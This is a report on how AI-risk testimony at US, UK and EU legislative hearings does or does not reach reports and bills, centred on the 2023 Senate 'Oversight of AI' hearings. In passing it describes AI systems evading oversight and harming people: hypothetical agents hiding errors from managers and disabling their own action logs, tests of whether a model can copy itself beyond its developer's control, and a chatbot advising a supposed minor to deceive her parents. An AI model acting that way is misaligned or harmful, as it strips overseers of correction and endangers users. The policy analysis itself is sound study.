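# Which AI risk claims reach legislators through hearing testimony

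## How testimony becomes part of the legislative record

At a committee hearing, members of a legislature question outsiders about a subject, usually in public. Since 2023, committees of the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the European Parliament have held hearings on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Witnesses have included executives and former employees of AI developers, university scientists, independent evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death. Some witnesses warned that AI would help people build weapons, and others that people might lose the ability to correct or stop it.

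Some of these warnings later appeared in committee reports and bills. It is harder to tell whether the testimony put them there, and the answer depends partly on how each legislature runs its hearings and writes its laws.

### The United States Congress

Witnesses testify to a congressional committee by invitation only, and the chair, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final decision on whom to invite. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold a particular one.

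If most of the minority party's members on a committee ask before a hearing ends, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day. They seldom use this right formally. In the House, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *House Committee Hearings* (2025), it is a fallback, and the majority normally negotiates with the minority and then invites the witnesses the minority wants. The chair still controls the schedule. Committees can also choose the order of speakers so that one witness answers another, or feature a celebrity prominently to attract the press.

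Each witness files written testimony, a prepared statement, before speaking. Senate rules ask for it at least a day ahead, and committees seldom limit its length, according to the research service's companion guide on testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). At the hearing the witness gives only a brief summary, so the two versions can differ a good deal. For example, a witness who says at the hearing that AI could cause a catastrophe may have filed ten pages of sources and qualifications the day before.

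House witnesses from outside government must also disclose certain interests. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists them: federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the subject, payments from foreign governments, and any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the hearing. The list does not include private funding, so a researcher whose laboratory depends on grants from an AI company, or from a foundation concerned about AI, would not have to disclose them under this rule.

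After the opening statements, House members question witnesses under a five-minute limit, and some Senate committees have a similar limit. The parties usually take turns, and staff often draft the questions. Five minutes is little time to test a technical claim, so senators often send further questions in writing, and the committee may print the answers.

All of this goes into the hearing record, the official file of the hearing, which can include the transcript, the written testimony, the later answers and any documents members submit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the website POPVOX, lists some two dozen articles, letters and statements that members submitted for a House Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on AI and competition on 2 April 2025. One of them, from Representative Jerrold Nadler, was a two-year-old CNBC article about a warning from Elon Musk, who was not a witness, that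 AI is among the biggest risks to civilisation. A risk claim can therefore enter the record without anyone at the hearing making it or having to defend it.

A hearing does not change the law by itself. A committee must mark up a bill, meaning its members debate, amend and vote on the text. If they approve it, they report it to the full chamber, often with a written report giving their reasons. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

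### The UK Parliament

In Britain, select committees hold the hearings that matter most for AI. These are cross-party groups of MPs or members of the House of Lords that investigate a subject and report on it, and ministers cannot sit on them. An inquiry typically starts with a public call for written evidence, which anyone may submit. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), members use the submissions to prepare their questions and often to decide whom to question. The committee then questions witnesses and publishes a transcript of their answers, which are known in the UK as oral evidence.

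Most inquiries end in a report with recommendations. The committee cannot require anyone to carry them out, but the government must respond formally and should do so within two months. Replies often take longer, as the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes in *Select committees*. Chairs try to get every member to endorse the report, because a unanimous report is more likely to win support across parties. That presumably favours warnings that members of all parties can accept over the most alarming ones.

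Lords committees take up specialist subjects for which MPs have less time, as the UK Parliament explains in *Select Committees*, and unlike Commons committees they do not shadow government departments. A general election ends every Commons committee and its inquiries, and any draft report that MPs have not yet agreed stays unpublished.

Unlike committees in Washington, select committees do not amend bills. Separate legislative committees do that work, as the Hansard Society points out in *Select Committees* (2019). Even if a select committee fully accepts a witness's warning, it cannot write that warning into a bill.

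### The European Parliament

European Parliament committees may hear experts when they consider it essential to their work on a subject. The Parliament publishes the programmes and the speakers' contributions on its *Hearings* page. Since July 2024 it has also had "special scrutiny hearings", in which members question one or more Commissioners, the heads of the EU's executive, on a matter of major political importance (Mańko, 2024, *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*).

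The text of an EU law is developed outside hearings, starting with a proposal from the European Commission. The responsible committee in the European Parliament then appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position and later negotiates it. Other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the work, and members propose amendments to the draft. The version that the committee or the full Parliament approves becomes the Parliament's mandate for negotiating with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

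These talks, called trilogues, are held in private. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) explains that the negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise text. The Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss. The Parliament's team must report back to its committee, but EU judges found that this did not make up for the lack of transparency, because nobody kept detailed and uniform minutes.

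Trilogues are also the normal route. Negotiators held 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term, and only 118 of the 415 files went through without one. Once negotiators have a deal, the committee votes on it as a whole. In principle, the full Parliament can still amend it, but any change would reopen the talks with the Council. A warning from an expert hearing might be added to the compromise column or removed from it, and no public minutes would show who wanted the change.

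### Three kinds of claim

Witnesses make many different claims about AI risk, but most come down to three kinds.

A misuse claim is about harm that someone causes on purpose with an AI system's help. An example is "A thief with no technical training could use a chatbot to write software that locks a hospital out of its own records."

A misalignment claim is about a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. An example is the claim that a company's AI agent, told to cut costs, might hide its errors from the managers who check its work. Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop such a system.

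A capability claim is a statement about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. An example is "By 2029 an AI system will be able to run a small business without staff."

It helps to distinguish these claims because they need different evidence. Researchers can often test a claim about present capabilities directly, but a claim about capabilities in 2029 is a forecast, and the best a witness can offer is a trend and an argument that it will continue. The hospital example includes a capability claim (the chatbot can write the software), but it also depends on whether the thief could have managed without the chatbot and whether the hospital's defences would have failed. Misalignment claims usually rest on behaviour in a test, so they depend on whether systems would behave the same way in ordinary use.

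Some testimony is hard to categorize. Suppose a chatbot keeps a distressed teenager talking late into the night. If its developer trained it to prolong conversations, the system is doing roughly what the company built it to do, but nobody intended to harm the child.

### Five stages of uptake

Uptake is how far a claim spreads after someone makes it. In a hypothetical example, a former engineer tells a Senate subcommittee that AI agents have switched off the logs that record their actions, and that developers should have to report every such case to the government within 72 hours.

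1. Spoken. The engineer makes the claim aloud or in written testimony, and it enters the hearing record. This takes little more than an invitation.
2. Repeated by a member. A senator tells a later hearing, or a reporter, that AI agents switch off their own logs. A question to the engineer during the same session is weaker, since staff may have copied it from the written testimony.
3. Adopted in a committee report. The committee states as its own view that agents disable their logs, or recommends the reporting rule. If the report only quotes the engineer alongside people who disagree, the claim has not reached this stage.
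4. Written into a bill. A senator introduces a bill that obliges developers to report any system that disables its logs.
5. Enacted. Both chambers pass the bill with that duty still in it, and it becomes law.

The engineer made a claim about how agents behave and a recommendation about what the government should do, and legislators can accept one without the other. Congress might enact the recommended reporting duty because members worry about hackers, without mentioning agents or their logs in the law. Or a committee might accept that agents disable their logs but decide that companies can deal with it themselves.

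Claims also get weaker as they move through these stages. "Within 72 hours" can become "without unreasonable delay", and "disables its logs" can become "serious incident", which a company's lawyers may read more narrowly than the engineer meant. A claim can also skip stages, since a senator may introduce a bill the morning after a hearing without any committee report.

The same five stages apply in Britain and the EU with small changes. In Britain, the government replies to a select committee's report, and ministers may accept a claim in it, reject it or promise to consider it. Acceptance is only a promise, so the claim doesn't reach stage four until it appears in bill text. In the EU, a draft law usually exists before the Parliament begins its work, so stage four means an amendment that the Parliament adopts. A warning may also appear in a recital, one of the opening paragraphs that give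 the reasons for an EU law, without a matching duty in the law's articles.

### Why a bill that follows a hearing may owe it nothing

Suppose the engineer testifies in May and a bill with a 72-hour reporting duty appears in June. The testimony may have led to the bill, but at least three other explanations would fit the same sequence.

Many legislative hearings concern a bill that members have already introduced, and a sponsor with an unpublished draft may wait for the hearing to draw attention to it. Committees also hold hearings to gather material for a bill that nobody has written yet. But no rule requires members to draw on testimony when they draft legislation, or to act on a bill after a hearing on it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026).

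Or the committee may have picked the engineer because of the bill. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. When committees were exploring a subject without a bill, they invited more witnesses from universities, think tanks and government agencies. When they had a specific bill, they invited more from trade associations, unions and membership groups, partly to build a case for it.

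The remaining possibility is that something else led to both the testimony and the bill. A newspaper may have run the engineer's story in April, and the senator's staff may have read it, sent the invitation and started drafting in the same week. A campaign group may have brought the office model text. The testimony would then be one part of a larger push, and the bill might have been the same without the hearing.

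Information presented at hearings can affect the content of bills, as earlier research cited by Ban and colleagues found. But the order of events proves very little, so a claim that testimony influenced a bill needs more specific evidence.

Matching wording between testimony and a bill is the easiest sign of influence to check, and it is stronger evidence when the words are unusual. The 72-hour deadline in the invented bill is very weak evidence, because a drafter could have taken it from the EU's data protection law, which sets the same deadline for reporting breaches. A clause about systems that disable their own logs is much stronger evidence, unless the engineer borrowed the phrase from a document the drafters had also read.

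A citation in a committee report shows that the report's writers had the testimony and found it useful, but not that it changed their conclusions. Sponsors' statements are also limited evidence of influence. A senator who says "this bill exists because of what we heard in May" may be telling the truth, but also benefits politically from sharing credit with a brave former employee or a grieving parent.

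A change between drafts is usually better evidence than any of these. If an April draft lacks a duty to report disabled logs and the June text includes one, a hearing held between them is a serious candidate for the source, though so are news and lobbying from the same weeks. The case for the hearing is strong when several signs support it, for example when a new clause uses the witness's own unusual terms and the committee report cites the testimony as the reason for it.

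Public access to this evidence varies. Congress publishes successive versions of a bill once a member has introduced it, but private drafts generally stay unpublished. British select committee reports list the people and organisations that gave evidence, which helps explain the report but not any later bill. In the EU, the decisive weeks of negotiation take place in closed trilogues, though a change to the European Parliament's rules on the declaration of input, passed in 2025 by 653 votes to 0, now helps a little. Rapporteurs must list the lobbyists and foreign authorities whose input they included in their reports. The list is close to a signed admission of influence, but it covers only the rapporteur's own text, and the rule change came a year after the EU adopted its AI Act.

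## Who is invited to testify on AI

A warning given at a hearing can influence a law only if a committee invites someone who will give it. Research on whom committees invite is uneven. One count covers hundreds of thousands of congressional witnesses but stops in 2018. The closest study for AI covers 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings.

### Congress from 1960 to 2018

For a study in the *American Political Science Review*, Ban and colleagues collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses, matched the employers against a list of more than a million organisations, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types. Federal officials were by far the largest group, at 25%. State and local governments supplied 10.6%, corporations 8.9%, universities and think tanks 8.5%, trade associations 6.5%, private citizens 2.8% and labour unions 2.3%. Corporations and their trade associations together supplied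 about 15% of witnesses, a rough baseline for judging the AI hearings.

The study also measured how analytical the testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the largest share of such words, and private citizens and religious groups used the smallest. The gap was modest, about 32 words in a testimony of average length, and a word count cannot distinguish a sound argument from one that only sounds technical.

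Corporations, like researchers and agencies, got a larger share of the witness seats when a House committee had no bill yet. AI was a new subject in 2023 and the early hearings were mostly exploratory, so a high corporate share is partly to be expected.

When one party held the House and the other the White House, federal officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by two points, more than a fifth of their usual share. Committees invited fewer officials mainly when the hearing concerned one of the president's priorities.

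The finding closest to AI concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on new technologies. Republican leaders in the House eliminated its funding in 1995, and Congress still lacked the office during the AI boom of 2023. After the office closed, the share of researchers among witnesses dropped by at least 24%, relative to other committees, in the two House committees that had used it most. The office's staff had helped members find experts and judge between them, but the House also cut committee staff in 1995, so the effects of the two changes cannot be fully separated.

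A newer dataset, *C-QUERI* (2025), splits 16,130 hearings into questions and answers. It does not fill the gap because its transcripts end in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Six Senate hearings on AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony and covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

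Leach first listed every witness with an affiliation and a category, such as "tech industry" or "academia". She then marked passages of testimony one to six lines long and grouped them by theme to find which understandings of AI the participants shared. This method, called thematic analysis, is good at showing how people talk about a subject but weaker at showing how often they talk that way. Leach gives no totals for each theme, and she does not report that a second reader coded the same passages.

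Her figures for the witnesses do not agree with each other. The methods section gives 21 people, but a later passage says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix names 21, and no combination of whole hearings adds up to 16. A recount from the appendix gives this:

| Leach's category | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tech industry only | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) | 8 |
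| Research and tech industry | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell | 3 |
| Formerly tech industry | Helen Toner, William Saunders | 2 |
| Other academics | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch | 3 |
| State government | David Scanlan | 1 |

Industry's share is therefore 38% if one counts only the eight people whom Leach labels solely as tech industry. Adding the three who combined research with industry ties raises it to 52%, and adding the two former insiders as well raises it to 62%. The last figure is close to "ten of sixteen", but it includes as industry voices both Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise it, and Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems.

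Ban and colleagues classify witnesses by current employer. By that measure, 12 of the 21 witnesses (57%) came from companies or trade associations, including those in media, compared with 15% historically. Seven (33%) held university posts, compared with 8.5% historically, so business and academia were both overrepresented by a factor of about four. No federal officials testified, though at their usual rate a list of 21 would include five. Scanlan, who was New Hampshire's secretary of state, was the only witness who would have had to enforce whatever rules the senators wrote. No union witness testified either, but unions usually testify so rarely that this is unsurprising in such a short list.

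### The three beliefs Leach found

The first belief is that AI will bring enormous benefits. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the July hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping stop climate change alongside screening X-rays as "enormously productive uses" of AI, without repeating Altman's caveat. This is Leach's best example, because the same senator chaired both hearings and the change in wording is clear. It does not prove that Blumenthal got the idea from Altman, since people had been promising for years that AI would cure cancer.

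Leach also quotes Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, who told the senators that success would be worth at least $14 quadrillion but did not explain the figure. She reads this as a sign that academics shared the industry's optimism. But Russell called the sum a magnet pulling everyone forward, which sounds at least as much like an explanation of why companies would not slow down on their own.

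The second belief is that AI development is inevitable. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, because the algorithms were public and anyone could send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

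The third is what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that the country must stay ahead of its rivals. Gupta warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building its Communist Party's values into its systems, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets.

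### Did industry narrow the options?

Leach argues that these beliefs together ruled out the stronger options. If the benefits are vast, present harms such as automated scams, biased decisions and the energy use of data centres seem acceptable. If AI is inevitable, there is no point in discussing whether to slow it down. And if strict rules are seen as Chinese, a senator who proposes them has to explain why they are not un-American. She points out that the beliefs also conflict, since the industry describes its technology as both unstoppable and too fragile for firm regulation.

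Privacy hearings offer a precedent. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that executives at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 always presented privacy as users' control over their own data. That definition let companies keep collecting the data, and the Federal Trade Commission often deferred to industry practice in its guidance.

One argument for inviting AI companies to testify is that they know things nobody else does. In 2023 only OpenAI knew what its unreleased models could do and what its own testers had found, and a committee that left such companies out would have heard mostly outsiders' guesses. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, made a milder version of this argument when he opened a series of private AI meetings that September, saying that Congress needed help from the people who build AI systems and from sceptics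 inside and outside the industry.

In The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a myth that only the people who build AI understand it well enough to inform regulation, and said they were among the last people she would want Congress to consult. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said that executives encouraged the view that AI was too hard for Congress because that view left accountability in their own hands.

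Leach's data partly support each side. She describes industry witnesses laying out the beliefs and senators taking them up, but Booker spoke of the genie in May 2023, before Dally did in September. Coons also raised China in May, and the industry witnesses Leach quotes on China and the American lead, Dally and Gupta, testified later. Leach labels one of Dally's remarks as coming from the May hearing, but he was not a witness there. So senators held at least some of these beliefs before the witnesses she quotes had spoken.

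Legislators may still have got these claims from the industry outside the hearings. West thought the friendly tone of Altman's hearing showed how well his private dinner with lawmakers had worked. Lobbyists have much more time with members than witnesses do, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies in 2025, 30% of all AI lobbyists. If the industry influences legislators mainly through private meetings, the hearings would reflect that influence rather than cause it.

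A pause did drop out of consideration, even though Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified at the July hearing. But Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, also proposed a framework with an oversight body and compulsory licences for some AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that senators would consider only light regulation. Altman had asked for licensing himself, though, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Daily Beast that licences could favour the large companies that can afford them. This supports a narrower version of Leach's argument, that the strict option still under consideration was one a leading company wanted.

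The passages Leach quotes give the least support to the claim about special knowledge. Dally's point about published algorithms was public knowledge, Montgomery stated a policy preference, and Gupta cited a law professor's book. The clearest inside information is Altman's admission that current systems could not yet do what he hoped for, and Blumenthal's version left that admission out. The passages are not a fair sample, though, because Leach picked them to illustrate shared beliefs and would not have included a dry answer about how a company tests its models.

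A better test would compare hearings with and without company executives. No AI executive testified at the hearing on journalism or the one with former insiders, and none of the passages she labels by hearing comes from either. If senators voiced the same three beliefs at those two hearings, the witness list probably matters less than she thinks.

### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer's private meetings were larger than any of these hearings. He argued in June 2023 that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI because, VentureBeat reported, they revolve around senators' questions and would not help find a path to legislation. He and three other senators, two of them Republicans, hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December.

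The first Senate AI Insight Forum drew more than 65 of the 100 senators. The Daily Beast counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 guests, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The hosts kept out the press and let senators submit questions only in writing. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that billionaires wanted to lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked. Senator Josh Hawley thought it was ridiculous to have monopolists tell senators how to regulate them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher on the guest list, said the forum had too few academics and advocacy groups, and suspected that officials wrongly assumed such people knew less about the technology.

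Later guest lists were more balanced. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, lists who attended each meeting. After six forums, 44 of the 108 guests (41%) had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which includes think tanks and unions), and 14 from universities. Union representatives made up 13 of the first 127 guests (10%), more than four times their historical share of congressional witnesses.

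But fewer senators saw the more balanced panels. Only two joined the four hosts for any part of the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios". Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, welcomed the wider range of voices but noted that the unbalanced first meeting was perhaps the most visible. The last forum, on national security, was also lopsided. Of its 21 guests, Miller found two from civil society groups and one from a union, alongside many from technology and defence companies.

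At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Russell, who was there, told Tech Policy Press that several people answered zero and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest. If he is right, this suggests that industry witnesses may distort the picture by denying risks as well as by promising benefits. But this is the account of one participant with strong views on the question, and there is no public transcript to check it against.

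The forums left some written record. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, lists statements from 15 of the 17 participants. These show the case each person brought to the meeting, but not how the others answered it or what senators thought of it. That makes influence on later bills very hard to trace, especially since any substantive work would happen among committee staff, as Axios (2023) noted before the first forum. Closed sessions have continued since, including Senator Bernie Sanders's private briefing in September 2026.

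### Newer hearings, and other parliaments

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI witnesses for the Congress that began in 2025, so the evidence here comes from individual hearings. At a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025, the witnesses included the US Chamber of Commerce, an investor and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes a witness for the Democrats defending state laws. Thierer testified again in September, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. The law firm Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) names him and two other Republican witnesses, from the University of Texas and the Stimson Center. All three argued for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists one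 more witness, the law professor Neil Richards.

None of the four witnesses at the September hearing appeared as a company employee. Industry's share would be zero under Leach's categories, and Ban and colleagues would classify all four as research witnesses, yet three of them argued for something AI companies wanted. Counting witnesses by employer can therefore miss much of the support for industry at a hearing. It can also overstate that support when the "industry" witness is a former employee with a complaint.

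The British figures are older and do not concern AI. In *Parliamentary select committees*, Berry and Kippin classed 21% of nearly 600 select committee witnesses from a single month in late 2013 as independent experts, mainly academics and researchers. The share was much higher in the Lords (39%) than in the Commons (14%). If that gap still holds, a Lords inquiry into AI would hear proportionally more academics than a Commons one. Marc Geddes of the University of Edinburgh, who spent a year studying how committees use evidence, has since found that they give growing weight to witnesses' lived experience and to how well witnesses represent wider society.

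*Between Cheap Talk and Epistocracy* (Coen and Katsaitis, 2018) examined everyone who took part in the hearings of three European Parliament committees between 2009 and 2014. It found a core of organisations representing the dominant interests, alongside research bodies that got special access as experts and made the debates less political.

The political groups still control who is invited. In March 2025 the committee on constitutional affairs invited the law professor Alberto Alemanno to a hearing on electoral law, writing that the groups' coordinators had endorsed him. It later withdrew the invitation. This account comes from The Good Lobby, which Alemanno founded, so it gives his side of the dispute.

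## US Senate, May 2023: OpenAI's chief executive proposes licensing

Members of the House Oversight Committee had already heard from AI experts earlier in 2023, including Aleksander Mądry of MIT, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Eric Schmidt, who chaired an AI-focused nonprofit. Mądry warned that chatbots gave wrong answers and could reinforce bias, and he told members not to leave the rules to large technology companies, according to Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech*. Hickok said the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage the technology. Representative Nancy Mace read an opening statement and later revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

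Blumenthal opened the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 in a similar way, by playing a recording that sounded like him giving his opening remarks. He then explained that voice-cloning software had produced the audio and ChatGPT had written the words. Thirteen senators attended, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was known for criticising current AI. The hearing was the first of the six that Leach coded.

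### Which warnings came with evidence

The warning about elections had the most evidence behind it. Hawley described a paper by researchers at MIT and Google, who had adapted language models to the media that particular groups consume and predicted those groups' survey answers. He asked what a campaign or a foreign government might do with such predictions. Altman replied that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), cites a study that OpenAI published with Stanford and Georgetown researchers on how propagandists could use language models. Marcus cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, on how talking to an opinionated model changes users' views. Senator Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters where to go if lines were long at a church polling place in Minnesota, and it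 made up an address, 1234 Elm Street.

None of this evidence shows that AI threatened democracy itself, as Marcus claimed. Predicting survey answers does not show that a model can change votes. The paper on opinionated models comes closest, but views that shift during a conversation may shift back before election day. A false polling address matters only if voters see and believe it. Altman similarly wrote that someone has to distribute false content before it can do significant harm.

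Marcus used individual cases to show that chatbots give false and harmful answers. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. A third told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Such cases show that these things happen but not how often. Altman gave rates instead, writing that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content and refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's rules forbid. OpenAI had measured both figures itself, and the first only compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, so a senator could not work out from it how often GPT-4 was wrong.

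Blumenthal began the exchange about jobs by misreading an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman went along with this and said GPT-4 would automate some jobs away entirely but that better ones would follow. In writing, he cited OpenAI's preliminary study of the labour market. Marcus said, without citing a study, that he thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years.

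Marcus then told the senators that he doubted employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was. Altman answered that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but described none. The claim's only support was his position, and it was too vague for anyone in the room to test or dispute.

Altman was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", beyond its developer's control. His written testimony mentions that the Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, had done preliminary testing of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain autonomous actions. It does not give the result, so the senators learned that OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to test for it, but not whether GPT-4 had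 shown any sign of it. Marcus said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. The program existed, but the cybersecurity harm he feared from it was a prediction. Montgomery told the senators, also without offering evidence, that AI systems were within people's control "today".

### Altman's licence

Altman's proposal expanded during the morning. In his written testimony, he had asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for the development and release of the most capable models. In his opening statement, he changed this to licensing and testing. He didn't mention a new agency in either.

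Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman agreed that they should, and that an agency should be able to take the licence away. When Senator John Kennedy later asked what rules should be adopted, Altman first proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed that models pass specific safety tests before release and that independent auditors check the results.

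Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, though Congress would have to change the threshold as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to require a licence for any model with certain capabilities, with lighter rules for startups, open-source projects and researchers with weaker models. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant, Altman offered to send a considered answer later. Pressed further, he named the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

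Persuasion is a poor threshold for the licence because, read literally, it would have covered GPT-4. Altman had just told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what current models could do. But he had also told Hawley that he was nervous about how models might manipulate voters in the 2024 election, and Marcus had cited research in which a language model had already changed people's views.

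The licence was also meant to address the dangers with the least evidence behind them. The studies and demonstrations at the hearing concerned present-day models, and mostly elections and false answers. For models that might escape or help make a pathogen, the senators had only Altman's judgement and one test without a result. A government may reasonably want rules in place before a dangerous model exists, but senators who supported the licence were mostly trusting Altman, who had proposed it.

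### IBM's and Marcus's alternatives

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery defended "precision regulation", IBM's plan for rules on particular uses of AI. She compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane, and wrote that the rules for those products depend on the use, not on the wrench. Under the plan, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets a loan would face strict ones, including an assessment of its effects on the public. She called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications.

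Hirono saw that a regulator would have difficulty classifying a general-purpose tool by its use, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. IBM also had an interest in the answer because it sells to businesses and runs no consumer chatbot. It wanted the rules on chatbots to apply to the companies that deploy them to the public.

Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency for the technology, and she said she did not think so. He said he could not understand how anyone could think that about what was perhaps "the most transformative technology" ever. She conceded that some tools might need licences. Senator Cory Booker questioned her more gently, and she agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

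Her position hardened again in writing. At the hearing, Blumenthal said that the duty of care she favoured fitted the idea of a private right of action, which lets people who have suffered harm sue directly, and she answered, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked for enforcement by agencies "rather than through a private right of action" and for federal preemption of state laws, and said AI needed no new liability framework. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman wrote that a wide range of existing laws already applied to AI, a point consistent with IBM's position.

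Marcus wanted outsiders to review AI systems before companies released them widely, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. A company planning to release a system to 100 million people would have to argue that its benefits outweighed its harms, and independent scientists would check the argument. An agency would keep monitoring systems after release and could recall them. In his later *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), he added that small research deployments should need little more than registration.

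This scheme depends on how many people use a system, not on what it can do. Counting users is easier than measuring capabilities, and the rule would have covered the chatbots that were causing the problems Marcus described. It is less suited to misuse, because a model that helps someone make a weapon needs only one user. Marcus also asked for licences, but mainly so that investigators could trace harm back to the company responsible.

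Gary Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about holding back mass deployment. Altman opposed a pause with a fixed end date and wanted developers to meet safety standards instead. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so the pause would apparently have had little effect on the company.

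### Would a licence protect OpenAI?

Senator Peter Welch, who favoured an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said an agency might slow American companies while China moved ahead, or impose burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator. He said the government might appear to act while the cost of complying kept out "the little players".

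Hawley thought federal agencies usually get captured by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman asked whether people couldn't already do so. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal also doubted agencies, saying Congress could create ten of them, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them". When Booker raised the danger of a few companies controlling the technology, Altman answered that this also had a benefit, because regulators would have fewer leading developers to watch.

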